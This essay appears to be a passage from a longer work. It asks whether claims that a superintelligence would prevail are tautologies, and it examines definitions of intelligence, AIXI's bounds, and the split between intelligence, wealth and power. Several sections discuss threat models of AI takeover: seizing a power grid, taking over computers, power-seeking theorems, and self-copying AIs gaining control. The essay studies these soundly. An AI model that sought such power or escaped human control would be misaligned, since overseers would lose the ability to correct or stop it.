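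He did say what a good definition should achieve. It shouldn't be tied to human abilities as IQ tests are, which he compares to designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon. It should give credit for creative shortcuts, such as plucking the opponent's queen off the board. And it shouldn't give a high score to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

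### From bits to prediction and steering

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the definition in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), describing intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization of the world according to its own preferences. Yudkowsky used it again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) while discussing whether an AI could repeatedly improve itself. He warned readers not to rely on it there, because he had invented it for other work and because the narrowness of a target doesn't correspond closely to much that we can observe in history.

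Yudkowsky compared himself to an early scientist investigating why fire is hot. If the scientist defines fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, the definition already contains a theory, and a false one. It is safer to point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks. For intelligence, this means pointing at whatever comes out of brains that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. On this view, a definition is poor if the features it groups together don't help us predict anything. He also wrote that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality".

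He had made a similar argument in 2008 in *Optimization*, writing that if an AI hacks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity, it won't help to say that it wasn't really intelligent. He argued that the important question is whether the AI is a powerful optimization process, because an AI with little ability to steer the future could do little good or harm on a global scale.

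Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* (Matthan, 2025) illustrates prediction with our reliable guess that the sun will rise in the east, and steering with following directions from one place to another. The book's online supplement, *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that we can score predictions objectively, but to judge steering we also have to know the destination.

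Some scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If her reward equals the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true, claiming 100 percent gets her 0.8 on average, while honestly reporting 80 percent for blue and 20 percent for not blue gets her 0.68. If her reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, she does best by reporting her true beliefs. Claiming 100 percent would then bring an infinite penalty if the sky turned out not to be blue.

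The logarithm has therefore moved from steering to prediction. In 2008 Yudkowsky used it to measure how small a target an agent had hit, but the supplement doesn't measure steering in bits, set a baseline or divide by resources. It also treats narrow systems more favorably. Deep Blue's confinement to chess once counted against calling it intelligent, but the supplement says that Stockfish, a modern chess program, does the work of steering within chess, and that the stock market does the work of prediction for short-term share prices. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, observes that markets meet the definition because they both predict and steer. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that, since they mean "intelligence" to cover very different kinds of system, but then meeting the definition is not evidence that a system is dangerous.

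Separating prediction from steering makes part of the success claim easier to test. We can check a system's forecasts without knowing whether it achieves its goals, so the claim that a superb predictor would also be superb at achieving its goals is not true by definition. There is reason to doubt it. A weather model that could run experiments would forecast better than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather. We can't check steering ability separately from success, because being good at steering means achieving the goal.

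## What follows from these definitions and what does not

If being good at steering just means reaching the destination, it is hardly news that a superb steerer would get there. Critics of the AI risk argument build the tautology charge on this observation. At its strongest, it runs:

1. Proponents define intelligence as success in achieving goals.
2. They define a superintelligence as a system with far more intelligence than any human.
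3. So the success claim says only that a system supremely good at achieving its goals would achieve them.
4. No observation could count against this. If a machine failed, proponents could say that it hadn't been a superintelligence.
5. A statement that no observation could count against tells us nothing about the machines people might build.
6. So proponents have given us no reason to think that such a machine would prevail.

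The charge that AI risk claims are true by definition applies to Tegmark's "will therefore prevail", which rests on the definition alone. It does not apply to Grace's two reasons for the success claim, because neither depends on how anyone defines intelligence. Where the charge does apply, it shows only that the claim lacks support, not that it is false.

The inference from "good at achieving goals" to "would achieve them" is doubtful. An excellent surgeon still loses patients, because "excellent" describes her record over many operations, not the result of the next one. The claim that a superintelligent system would achieve its goals is a tautology only if "superintelligent" means that the system succeeds, rather than that it performs well overall.

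### The argument over a name

Some writers preferred the phrase "really powerful optimization process" to "AI", because "AI" makes people picture something like a human mind. Critics on internet forums have objected that the phrase makes claims about AI risk true by definition. One complained that it asserts what its users ought to argue for, and compared it to renaming the Moon the Great Cheese to settle what the Moon is made of. Another proposed saying "scary AI" instead, so that everyone could agree that scary AI is scary by definition and move on to how a programmer might build one.

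Defenders answered, correctly, that introducing a concept doesn't claim that anything fits it. They also pointed out that the phrase "powerful optimization process" describes people and some things that nobody fears, so it can't imply danger by itself. Critics still objected that outsiders who hear the phrase may assume someone has already shown that AI will be powerful, which shifts the burden of proof to anyone who doubts it.

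A better objection is that calling intelligence "optimization" hides the difference between two tasks. A program can find a good shape for an aeroplane wing by running an enormous number of trials in a simulator. It optimizes powerfully, but only inside the simulation. To improve a wing in the real world without crashing thousands of aeroplanes, a system also needs a model of that world, some way to connect the model to the physical wing, and the means to get the wing built.

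The same critic imagined two agents with the same goals, including the goal of leaving the world much as it would have been without them. One has a faster processor, which makes it more intelligent. It can examine more plans, so it finds ones that change the world less. This is consistent with the success claim, since the agent achieves its goals. But it shows that an agent can be more successful without having more impact, and that the danger in the risk argument depends on the step about goals as much as on the step about success.

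### If the definition includes success in this world

If "superintelligent" means "succeeds in this world at whatever it aims for", then the charge is correct, because the claim that a superintelligence would succeed is a tautology. Under this definition, if engineers stopped a machine from seizing a power grid, the machine was not a superintelligence, however capable it had seemed.

Nobody can tell in advance whether a machine meets this definition. Developers can measure how fast a system works, how well it writes code and how often it beats people at games. These measurements are evidence for a prediction that the system would achieve its goals, and the two sides disagree about that prediction.

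Whether a machine counts as superintelligent also depends on its goal. The same program might succeed at making one paperclip and fail at making a trillion, so it would be superintelligent with the first goal but not the second. It is odd for a measure of intelligence to vary in this way, which is one reason most proponents would probably reject this reading if they were asked about it directly.

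### If the definition is an average

Suppose instead that "superintelligent" means having very high universal intelligence. In the three-environment example, A had the higher score but earned 0.2 in the third environment, where B earned 0.9. If our world is the third environment, A does much worse here than B, even though A is more intelligent by this definition.

An agent can have a much higher intelligence score and still do worse in our world. With the same weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, an agent that earns the maximum of 1 in the first two environments and nothing in the third, which represents our world, scores 0.75. A rival that earns 0.1 in each of the first two and 0.9 in the third scores 0.1875. The first agent is four times as intelligent on this measure, but it would earn nothing in our world.

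Perhaps an agent close to perfection would be safe from this. To check, we need to measure how far an agent falls short. Let V*(μ) be the highest reward that any agent could expect in environment μ, and let w(μ) be the environment's weight. The agent's shortfall there is V*(μ) − V(π, μ). Multiply each shortfall by the weight of its environment and add up the results to get a total, which we can call ε (epsilon):

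ε = Σ w(μ) × (V*(μ) − V(π, μ))

No agent can beat the best achievable result, so no shortfall is negative. That means no single item in the sum can be larger than the total. For a world of weight w, then, w times the shortfall is at most ε. Dividing both sides by w gives:

shortfall in that world ≤ ε/w

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* uses the same steps at the start of a proof about agents that maximize a weighted sum.

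If the best achievable reward is 1 in all three environments, the highest possible score is 0.875, and an agent with an ε of 0.05 scores 0.825, far above B's 0.5625. But its reward in our world, which has a weight of 0.125, could fall short of the best by as much as 0.05/0.125, or 0.4. This happens if the agent is perfect in the other two environments. It then earns 0.6 in our world, less than B's 0.9.

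The bound gets weaker as the world gets more complicated. If the shortest program for a world is 20 bits long, its weight is about one in a million. Since rewards never total more than 1, the bound is then informative only if ε is below one in a million. Our world would surely need a longer program, because the program has to specify where in the universe the agent is as well as the laws of physics. Picking out one of the roughly 10^80 atoms we can observe takes about 266 bits, unless there is some shorter way to describe the place. The bound therefore allows an agent to fail completely on Earth even if its overall score falls short of perfect by an amount too small for anyone to measure.

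This shows only that the definition allows a high scorer to fail here, not that one would. An agent built for one complicated world is likely to outdo the top scorer there. Hutter proves that a rival can do better than the top scorer in one environment only by doing worse in another, but the weights determine how much it can gain for a given loss. If the weights halve for every extra bit, a rival that scores 0.01 lower in one environment can score up to 0.32 higher in another whose program is five bits longer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. Although AIXI has the highest possible score, some agents certainly do better on Earth because they start out knowing a good deal about it.

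A stronger definition would require a superintelligence to do better than any human in every environment, including ours. But nothing could meet that requirement. Leike and Hutter show how to construct a "buddy environment" for any agent. One built for a particular person would lead both the person and the machine to a situation in which they would act differently, then give the highest reward forever to whoever acts as the person would and zero forever to anyone else. So every machine, however intelligent, does worse than the person in some environment.

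The other way is to give our own world more weight. With a weight of 0.9 and an ε of 0.05, the largest possible shortfall here is about 0.06, and the success claim (or at least the claim that the machine would do about as well as anything could) follows from the definition. But this is mostly a measure of success in our world, so we would have to find out how a machine does here to know whether it scores highly. As the weight of our world rises, the success claim gets closer to a tautology, but the claim that some machine is superintelligent becomes harder to establish.

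### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A defender might answer that an intelligent agent doesn't need to be built for our world, because it can learn which world it is in. Hutter proves this for environments where no mistake is final, because some way of acting brings the agent back to every situation again and again. In these environments, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum eventually gets about as much reward per round as one that knew the rules from the start. But the guarantee contains the factor 1/w, so in a complicated world "eventually" could be a very long time.

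In some environments, an agent can't undo its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen so far indicates which is which.

We can work out what this does to ε. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to heaven (a total reward of 1) and the right door to hell (a reward of 0). In a second world the doors are the other way round. Each world has a weight of 0.01. An agent that always goes left loses nothing in the first world and everything in the second, which adds 0.01 to ε. An agent that always goes right does the reverse, at the same cost. Tossing a coin costs half the reward in both worlds, and half of 0.01 twice over is again 0.01. Whatever the agent does,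 this pair of worlds alone puts ε at 0.01 or more. (If the weights differ, the agent should bet on the heavier world, and it loses at least the smaller weight.)

A short program can describe either of these worlds, so universal intelligence covers both and gives each a positive weight. No agent can therefore bring ε to zero. For this pair, the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is as weak as it can be. That value is correct because any agent that picks a door with certainty fails completely in one of the two worlds.

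Researchers have tried several ways around the problem, including having the agent explore more. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) finds that this is itself dangerous. It considers agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action that has failed a thousand times might still bring the highest reward forever on the next attempt. If one of the available actions would destroy the agent, it will eventually take that action.

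Theorists can also relax the standard, commonly by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent then counts as a success even after a mistake that leaves it with only equally bad options. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) finds strategies for some environments where early errors can't be undone, but these strategies are optimal only in a worst-case sense.

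Plaut and colleagues' solution is to let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, if lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests become increasingly rare. This is encouraging for building safe machines, but the success depends partly on the mentor's knowledge of the world. Developers supply something comparable when they train AI systems on human writing, which records many fatal mistakes that readers can avoid repeating. Whether this is enough to make a machine reliable in situations that no human has faced is an empirical question.

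People can't see behind the doors either. The success claim requires only that the machine do well enough to get its way against us. It could do that despite making some irreversible mistakes, so such mistakes don't prove that we would win.

### Goals that nobody can reach

An agent can come close to the best achievable result and still do poorly, because that result may itself be poor. In the extreme case, an environment gives zero reward whatever anyone does, so every agent has a shortfall of zero but gets no reward.

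A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* arranged games by how much intelligence can affect them, from chess and Go at one end, through blackjack, to fair roulette, where intelligence can't help at all. Suppose you have $100, want to leave with $200, and can bet on a wheel where red comes up exactly half the time and doubles your stake. Every bet breaks even on average, so you leave with $100 on average whatever system you use. If you left with $200 more than half the time, the average would be above $100. Even a superintelligence therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of success, which anyone can match by putting everything on red once.

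The commenter also asked what happens to optimization power when a domain makes some desirable outcomes impossible. In the example with 1,048,576 outcomes, the highest possible score was 20 bits. If the laws of physics rule out the 1,023 outcomes the system ranks highest, the best it can achieve is the 1,024th, which scores 10 bits. A perfect optimizer and a mediocre one may then get very similar scores.

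A machine in a real casino might time the ball, bribe the croupier or buy the building, but then it wouldn't be playing fair roulette. Proponents often suggest that the world offers many such opportunities and that a superintelligence would find ones we haven't thought of. They may be right, but this is a claim about the world, and no definition of intelligence supports it.

Proponents accept that some goals are hopeless. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page explaining the view that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, gives two examples. One is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is a contradiction. The other is to make a scrambled code, computed from the exact physical state of the universe, equal zero as often as possible. We wouldn't know where to start on this even if someone paid us to do it. So if "superintelligent" meant able to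 achieve every goal, nothing could be superintelligent.

### Rivals

Two systems with incompatible goals can't both succeed. Suppose two machines each have the goal of becoming the only power on Earth. They can't each have a 90 percent chance of succeeding, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100 percent. At most one of the machines can have a chance above one half.

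Under a definition of superintelligence that includes success, at most one of several competing machines can be a superintelligence. A machine could therefore stop being one because a company in another country had switched on its equal, even though nobody had changed the first machine's code. Being a superintelligence would then depend on a machine's competitors as well as on the machine itself, as being world champion does.

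Universal intelligence avoids this oddity because both machines can have excellent scores. Each machine's rival is part of its environment, and an equally capable rival makes good results hard to get there. But then the success claim fails for at least one of the two machines, even though both count as superintelligent.

It may not even be possible to predict the winner from scores. Suppose A reliably beats B, B reliably beats C, and C reliably beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Giving each system a single score could not predict all three results, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Nobody can tell from a definition how common such cycles would be among powerful AI systems.

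None of this should be very reassuring. If two machines fight over the planet, one of them fails to achieve its goal, and humans may well lose too. A machine with an impossible goal could do similar damage. If it took over every computer on Earth to work on Arbital's scrambled code, it would fail, and we would still have lost the computers. The four-step argument uses the success claim to get from bad goals to a bad future, but humans can lose control of the future without any machine achieving its goals.

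### From a definition to a machine

The discussion so far has assumed that a superintelligence exists. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction author Ted Chiang (2021) compares reasoning about such machines with Anselm's argument for the existence of God. His example is the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Chiang replies that defining such a machine is not sufficient reason to think we can build it.

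The standard objection to arguments like Anselm's illustrates the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* considers the argument that God has every perfection by definition, that existence is a perfection, and that God therefore exists. The two premises show at most that existence is part of the definition of God, so that nothing could count as God unless it existed. An atheist can accept this and still deny that anything counts as God.

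The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1970 that all ontological arguments for God's existence are either invalid or assume what they set out to prove, and that many have two closely related readings, one with each fault. "The superintelligence will get what it wants" similarly has two readings, which the word "the" makes easy to confuse. It can mean that if anything is a superintelligence, it will get what it wants. If success is part of the definition, this is certain, even if no superintelligence is ever built. Or it can mean that there will be a superintelligence and it will get what it wants. The risk argument needs this second reading, and the first half of it is a forecast about engineering.

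The comparison is only partly fair as a criticism of Good. He wrote "let an ultraintelligent machine be defined" and then described what would happen if one existed, without inferring that one would. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is more open to criticism. Even if each machine designs a better one, the improvements could keep shrinking. If the first machine is rated 100 on some scale, the first improvement is 50, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the ratings run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, rising forever without reaching 200.

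Chiang gives a real case in which self-improvement stops sooner. A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a computer. You can write a better compiler, translate it with the old one, and then have it translate itself, which makes it run faster. If you repeat the last step, you get an identical copy. Chiang accepts that this doesn't prove an intelligence explosion impossible. He is arguing about what counts as a good reason to believe in one, and his argument would hold even if engineers built Good's machine.

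In the seventeenth century, Descartes defended an argument much like the one in the Encyclopedia. Leibniz thought it also needed a proof that a supremely perfect being is possible. AIXI shows why the same kind of proof matters here. It has the top score by definition, yet no computer can run it. Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary programs can get as close to its score as you like, for example by storing in a table what AIXI would do up to a given round. But even if the agent could observe only a 0 or a 1 each round, a table for 300 rounds would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Such programs exist mathematically, but that doesn't help anyone build one.

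Less ambitious definitions don't have this problem. Human brains show that physical objects can be as intelligent as humans, and there is no logical reason to think that we are the limit. But it takes evidence to show that a far more intelligent machine is physically possible, more to show that people could build it with methods they are likely to find, and still more to show that they will. Proponents offer such evidence, including the speed of transistors and AI's record at Go. The comparison with Anselm applies only to arguments that rely on the definition instead of evidence.

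### Which claims need evidence

The table sorts the main claims by what is needed to establish them. "Follows by definition" covers any claim that can be derived from the definitions using only logic or arithmetic.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system that succeeds in this world at whatever it aims for would get what it wants. | Follows by definition | The claim repeats the definition. |
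| An agent with a higher universal intelligence score does better on a weighted average of environments. | Follows by definition | The score is that average. |
| An agent with an ε of 0.05 falls at most 0.4 short of the best result in a world of weight 0.125. | Follows by definition | The shortfall is at most ε/w. |
| For any machine and any person who would act differently from it, there is an environment where the person does better. | Follows by definition | A buddy environment rewards only the person's choice. |
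| Two systems with incompatible goals can't both succeed. | Follows by definition | "Incompatible" means that both goals can't come about. |
| A machine that scores far above humans on average would do better than humans in our world. | Needs evidence | Our world may have very little weight in the average. |
| A machine with far better learning, reasoning and planning than ours would get what it wants. | Needs evidence | This definition doesn't mention success. |
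| Our world offers a superintelligence some way to reach its goals. | Needs evidence | Some environments are like fair roulette. |
| A superintelligence would prevail over its rivals, including people equipped with other AI systems. | Needs evidence | The result depends on the rivals as well as the machine. |
| The goals of a superintelligence would conflict with ours. | Needs evidence | None of the definitions says what the goals are. |
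| A superintelligence is possible, and someone will build one. | Needs evidence | A definition can't show that anything meets it. |

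## Telling intelligence apart from wealth, strength and power

Anyone who defines intelligence as whatever achieves goals has to count money and high office as intelligence, because both help people achieve their goals. This matters for the risk argument because a new AI system has no bank account or legal authority of its own. If those are part of what "superintelligence" means, someone who predicts that engineers will build one also has to explain how it would get them.

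Hanson made this point against optimization power in his 2008 comment about wealth and power, and another commenter gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far less likely outcomes than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent. His gain is hard to classify, though, because a password is knowledge and so is in his head, where we expect to find intelligence rather than wealth.

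In his May 2026 essay, Patel takes the objection to its extreme by arguing that the definition he had given would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks we misjudge where power comes from because we think of games like Go and Diplomacy, which isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. In the real world, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority.

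Under a good way of separating intelligence from power, Stalin's political position wouldn't count towards his intelligence, someone who had just received a billion dollars would be no more intelligent than before, and a chess program would still be skilled at chess even with nobody to move its pieces.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson replied, "This really won't do," and proposed a *production function* instead, which is an economist's description of how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs. To illustrate the difference, the table gives the weight of tomatoes grown by each of two imaginary gardeners.

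| Gardener | With one bag of fertiliser | With two bags |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 kg | 14 kg |
| Ben | 8 kg | 12 kg |

Ann grows more than Ben from the same amount of fertiliser. But if Ann has two bags and Ben has one, she grows 7 kg per bag and he grows 8, so Ben ranks higher when we divide harvest by bags. Ann's score drops because she owns more, which is nearly the reverse of the original problem. The production function is the whole table. It shows that replacing Ben with Ann adds 2 kg with either one bag or two, and that a second bag adds 4 kg for either gardener.

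Dividing optimization power by resources also conflicts with how people use the word "intelligent". One commenter compared a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third-grader with a phone that uses a thousandth of the resources and thinks at the level of a second-grader. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, even though the phone is far more efficient.

Hanson admitted that his proposal leaves open the hard question of which inputs count as intelligence. Ann's extra 2 kg might come from knowing when to water the plants or from having a stronger back, and we can't tell which from the table.

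Yudkowsky answered by asking how Hanson would measure output. Weighing tomatoes is easy, but it is harder to measure the value of a scientific hypothesis, a design for a new drug or a plan to rescue an economy. Using the price people will pay doesn't solve the problem, because investors need some way to value these things themselves, and so does someone designing an AI. Intelligent agents also find routes to their goals that skip the usual steps, and an AI might even do away with money, which would leave no prices to measure anything by. Hanson replied that dividing by resources makes little sense even if we measure output in Yudkowsky's way, and that without market prices it would be harder still to group and measure the inputs. Each seems to be right about the weakness in the other's proposal.

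Explaining intelligence as optimization power divided by resources also risks being circular. A diamond is no use to someone dying of thirst in a desert, and the energy in atomic nuclei was no use to anyone until physicists learned how to release it. If a resource is whatever an intelligent agent can use to reach its goals, we need to know what intelligence is before we can divide by resources.

Hanson's approach works well for the billionaire, because we can ask how she would do with the same money as everyone else. IQ tests do roughly this by giving everyone the same time and forbidding mechanical aids, although they can't remove the advantage of a good education. The approach also works for the chess program if we count the person who moves the pieces as an input and give every program the same person. It is harder to apply to Stalin, because we would need to know what other people would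 have done in his place, and we can't observe that.

### What an agent takes into every environment

In *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, Michael Aird objects that if someone gave him a billion dollars, he could achieve his goals in a far wider range of environments but would be no more intelligent in the usual sense. Legg and Hutter's informal definition seems to imply that he would be more intelligent.

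A commenter replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. Legg and Hutter's formula rightly excludes that wealth, because the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its ability to reason.

The formula supports this. A life that begins with a billion dollars and a life that begins with nothing are two different environments, and the formula scores every agent in both. Money raises rewards wherever it is available, but it is equally available to every agent. Suppose each environment has a weight of 0.1. A shrewd agent would earn 0.9 in the rich life and 0.4 in the poor one, while a careless agent would earn 0.7 and 0.1. These two environments add 0.13 to the shrewd agent's score and 0.08 to the careless agent's. The careless agent earns more in the rich life than the shrewd agent does in the poor one, but the formula never compares those two results.

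Aird answered that the informal definition requires only a "wide range" of environments, and that a billion dollars also helps in a wide range. It would have helped almost anyone between 1900 and 2020 with most of their goals, though not someone living before about 1700. Knowing when each US president was born and died helps in far fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. So we can't distinguish intelligence from money just by saying that intelligence is useful in more situations.

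He then raised two harder cases, charisma and physical strength, which both seem to belong to a person rather than to their situation. If we reject a non-physical soul, human intelligence also comes down to facts about the body, so why should one bodily trait count and the others not?

The commenter replied that the formula scores learning algorithms. One algorithm can be more charismatic than another, because it has social skills built in or learns them quickly, but it can't be physically stronger. On this view, a program that runs in a large robot and then in a small one is the same agent in two environments. Charisma belongs partly to the agent, which chooses what to say, and partly to the environment, which includes advantages like a famous face. Aird accepted that the definition works under these assumptions, but pointed out that the paper he had cited gives the definition without stating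 them.

The commenter also conceded that the boundary is less clear for an agent that is a physical part of its world. For AI, the most important example is probably computing power. The formula scores the rule an agent follows and ignores how much computing the rule requires, but a machine with more computing power can follow better rules, as MC-AIXI did in Legg and Veness's tests. A billion dollars could buy an AI system much more time to think but couldn't buy Aird a faster brain, so a machine can turn wealth into intelligence much more easily than a person can.

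Aird instead suggests that intelligence helps an agent choose and develop plans that suit its values, as well as carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. He thinks this matters in practice because some people mean well but have harmful plans. More money may only help them do harm faster, while clearer thinking might lead them to change their plans. The distinction is useful, but wealthy people can also pay others to improve their plans.

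The commenter's version correctly gives the billionaire no credit for her fortune. It also works for the chess program, whose score doesn't change because the same rule produces its moves whether or not anyone carries them out. To score Stalin, we would have to know how he would have fared in a vast number of other lives. He was a cobbler's son and didn't inherit his office, so he must have contributed something to his own rise, but one career can't show how far he would have risen in those other lives.

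### The computational part

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), the computer scientist John McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes wealth and physical strength, which also help people achieve goals.

The chess program computes good moves even if nobody plays them, so it is still intelligent under this definition. Yudkowsky's readers argued about this case in 2008. One asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess without a human to move its pieces. Another asked how anyone could tell a Deep Blue with no output from a heavy metal box. A third joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate. We credit the disconnected Deep Blue with skill because we could connect it to a board and watch it win, which we can't do with the tree.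 So our evidence for the computational part still comes from the goals a system achieves when it has the means to act.

McCarthy's definition also requires us to know what a system's goals are. The AI researcher Rich Sutton addressed this problem in a 2016 note, which Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises. Sutton counts a system as goal-seeking if thinking about its outcomes is a more useful way to understand it than thinking about its mechanisms. Someone living with a thermostat does best to think of it as trying to keep the house at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it needs to think about its parts. So whether McCarthy's definition applies to a machine depends partly on who is trying to understand the machine.

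A bigger difficulty is that McCarthy's definition doesn't settle whether a faster computer makes a program more intelligent or just better equipped. McCarthy says nobody can yet describe in general what kinds of computational procedure we want to call intelligent. He thought the chess programs of his day used only a few of the mechanisms that human players use, and substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding. Beating a world champion this way took a machine that could examine 200 million positions a second. By the wording of his definition, all that computation is part of the program's intelligence, but he took the need for so much of it as a sign that the programmers didn't understand how to play chess efficiently.

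Officials and planners did much of the thinking behind Stalin's decisions. On his own, he may have been no cleverer than many of the people who worked for him. If we count all the thinking he could command as part of his intelligence, we are again counting the power of his office as intelligence.

### Measuring power separately

Another option is to define power separately. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and handcuffs greatly reduce their power because they make most goals harder to pursue.

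Their measure applies to a simplified world with a limited number of situations, or *states*. An agent moves between states by acting, and a goal is a list of the rewards for being in each one. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V\*(R, s) − R(s)]

V\*(R, s) is the total reward an agent would collect from state s if its goal were R and it played as well as possible. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards, so a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. We subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction at the front rescales the sum of rewards to the scale of a single reward.

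Suppose the goals are random, with every state's reward equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent in a dead end stays there forever, so the power of that state is the average reward, 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, it picks the better of the two. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so that is the state's power. With nine states to choose from, the power would be 9/10.

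Universal intelligence averages the performance of one agent's rule over environments, while Turner and colleagues measure the power of one situation in one environment by averaging over goals. They assume perfect play, so the agent's own skill doesn't affect the result. Stalin had enormous power by this measure, and so would anyone else in his position. The billionaire gains power when the money arrives and loses it if a thief takes it. The chess program can't affect anything, so it has the same power as an agent in a dead end, however well it plays. The results depend on which goals we average over, much as universal intelligence depends on its weights. For example, if the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has as much power as any state can have.

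Perfect play is a strange standard for a real agent. Some ticket would win next week's lottery, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second version that replaces perfect play with the best strategy the agent knows for each goal. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five places. Three are easy to find, but reaching each of the other two requires picking a single action from among an astronomical number of useless ones. With random goals of the same kind as before, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy places has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

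The agent's situation is the same in all three cases, so this version of power depends on skill as well as circumstances. Whether "more intelligence means more power" is a tautology depends on the version. The statement is false under the version that assumes perfect play, because skill makes no difference. Under the version that uses the best strategy the agent knows, learning better strategies for this particular world brings more power by definition, but only as much as the situation allows. For example, even the most knowledgeable agent possible has a power of 1/2 in a dead end.

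The claim that seeking power is the best strategy for almost any goal is also not true by definition, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In it, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can settle in any of three places. Going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can settle in only two of them. For two-thirds of random goals, the best place is one of the two that both routes reach, and going north is a detour.

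The theorems in the 2019 paper prove that the best strategies tend to seek power in worlds with certain symmetries, including many where someone can switch the agent off. Roughly, if one path offers copies of all the options on another path, plus more, then for every goal that favours the path with fewer options, swapping the rewards gives a goal that favours the path with more. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the result from the best strategies to a wide range of decision-making methods. The 2019 paper states that its theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also don't show whether an AI that sought power in our world would get it.

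### From intelligence to power

If intelligence excludes resources, the definition doesn't imply that a superintelligence would get what it wants. Proponents of that claim have to show that a machine could acquire enough money, allies or authority from its starting position, and that people wouldn't stop it first. Whether this is so depends on facts about computer security, banks, laws and whom people are willing to trust.

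Yudkowsky accepted part of this in 2008. He wrote that if two equally intelligent opponents have different resources, the richer one will usually win. In response to the saying that a tiger can eat you no matter how smart you are, he agreed that someone thrown naked into a pit with a tiger may well die, but said that a human with time to prepare can come back with a tank or some poisoned meat. The poisoned meat supports his view that intelligence can make up for a lack of strength. The tank is a less convincing example because it comes from factories and armies in which thousands of people cooperate, which is closer to Patel's account of power.

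Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, and he says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he doubts that training AI to be very good at tasks such as coding also makes it good at gaining power. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

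One reader asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The most powerful people may not be the most intelligent, because charisma and a taste for risk also matter, but intelligence could still be a strong input. This correction is fair and fits Hanson's production function, in which one input can matter a great deal without being the only one.

The same reader agreed that groups beat individuals but thought this shouldn't reassure anyone, because a single AI is already a group. It can copy itself, and the copies can share memories and weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI behaves. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Patel's essay developed the idea, arguing that among humans, one person may understand physics while another knows how to handle people, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the group. An AI could have both abilities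 and run as thousands of nearly identical copies, all working towards the same goals.

Copying could make it much easier to get a large group to cooperate, if the copies share their goals, but it doesn't make anyone else cooperate with them. Each copy also needs computing power, which usually belongs to a company that can switch it off. The commenter concludes that such systems will gain more and more control over the physical world as long as people create them and give them the opportunity. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether people would give them that opportunity.

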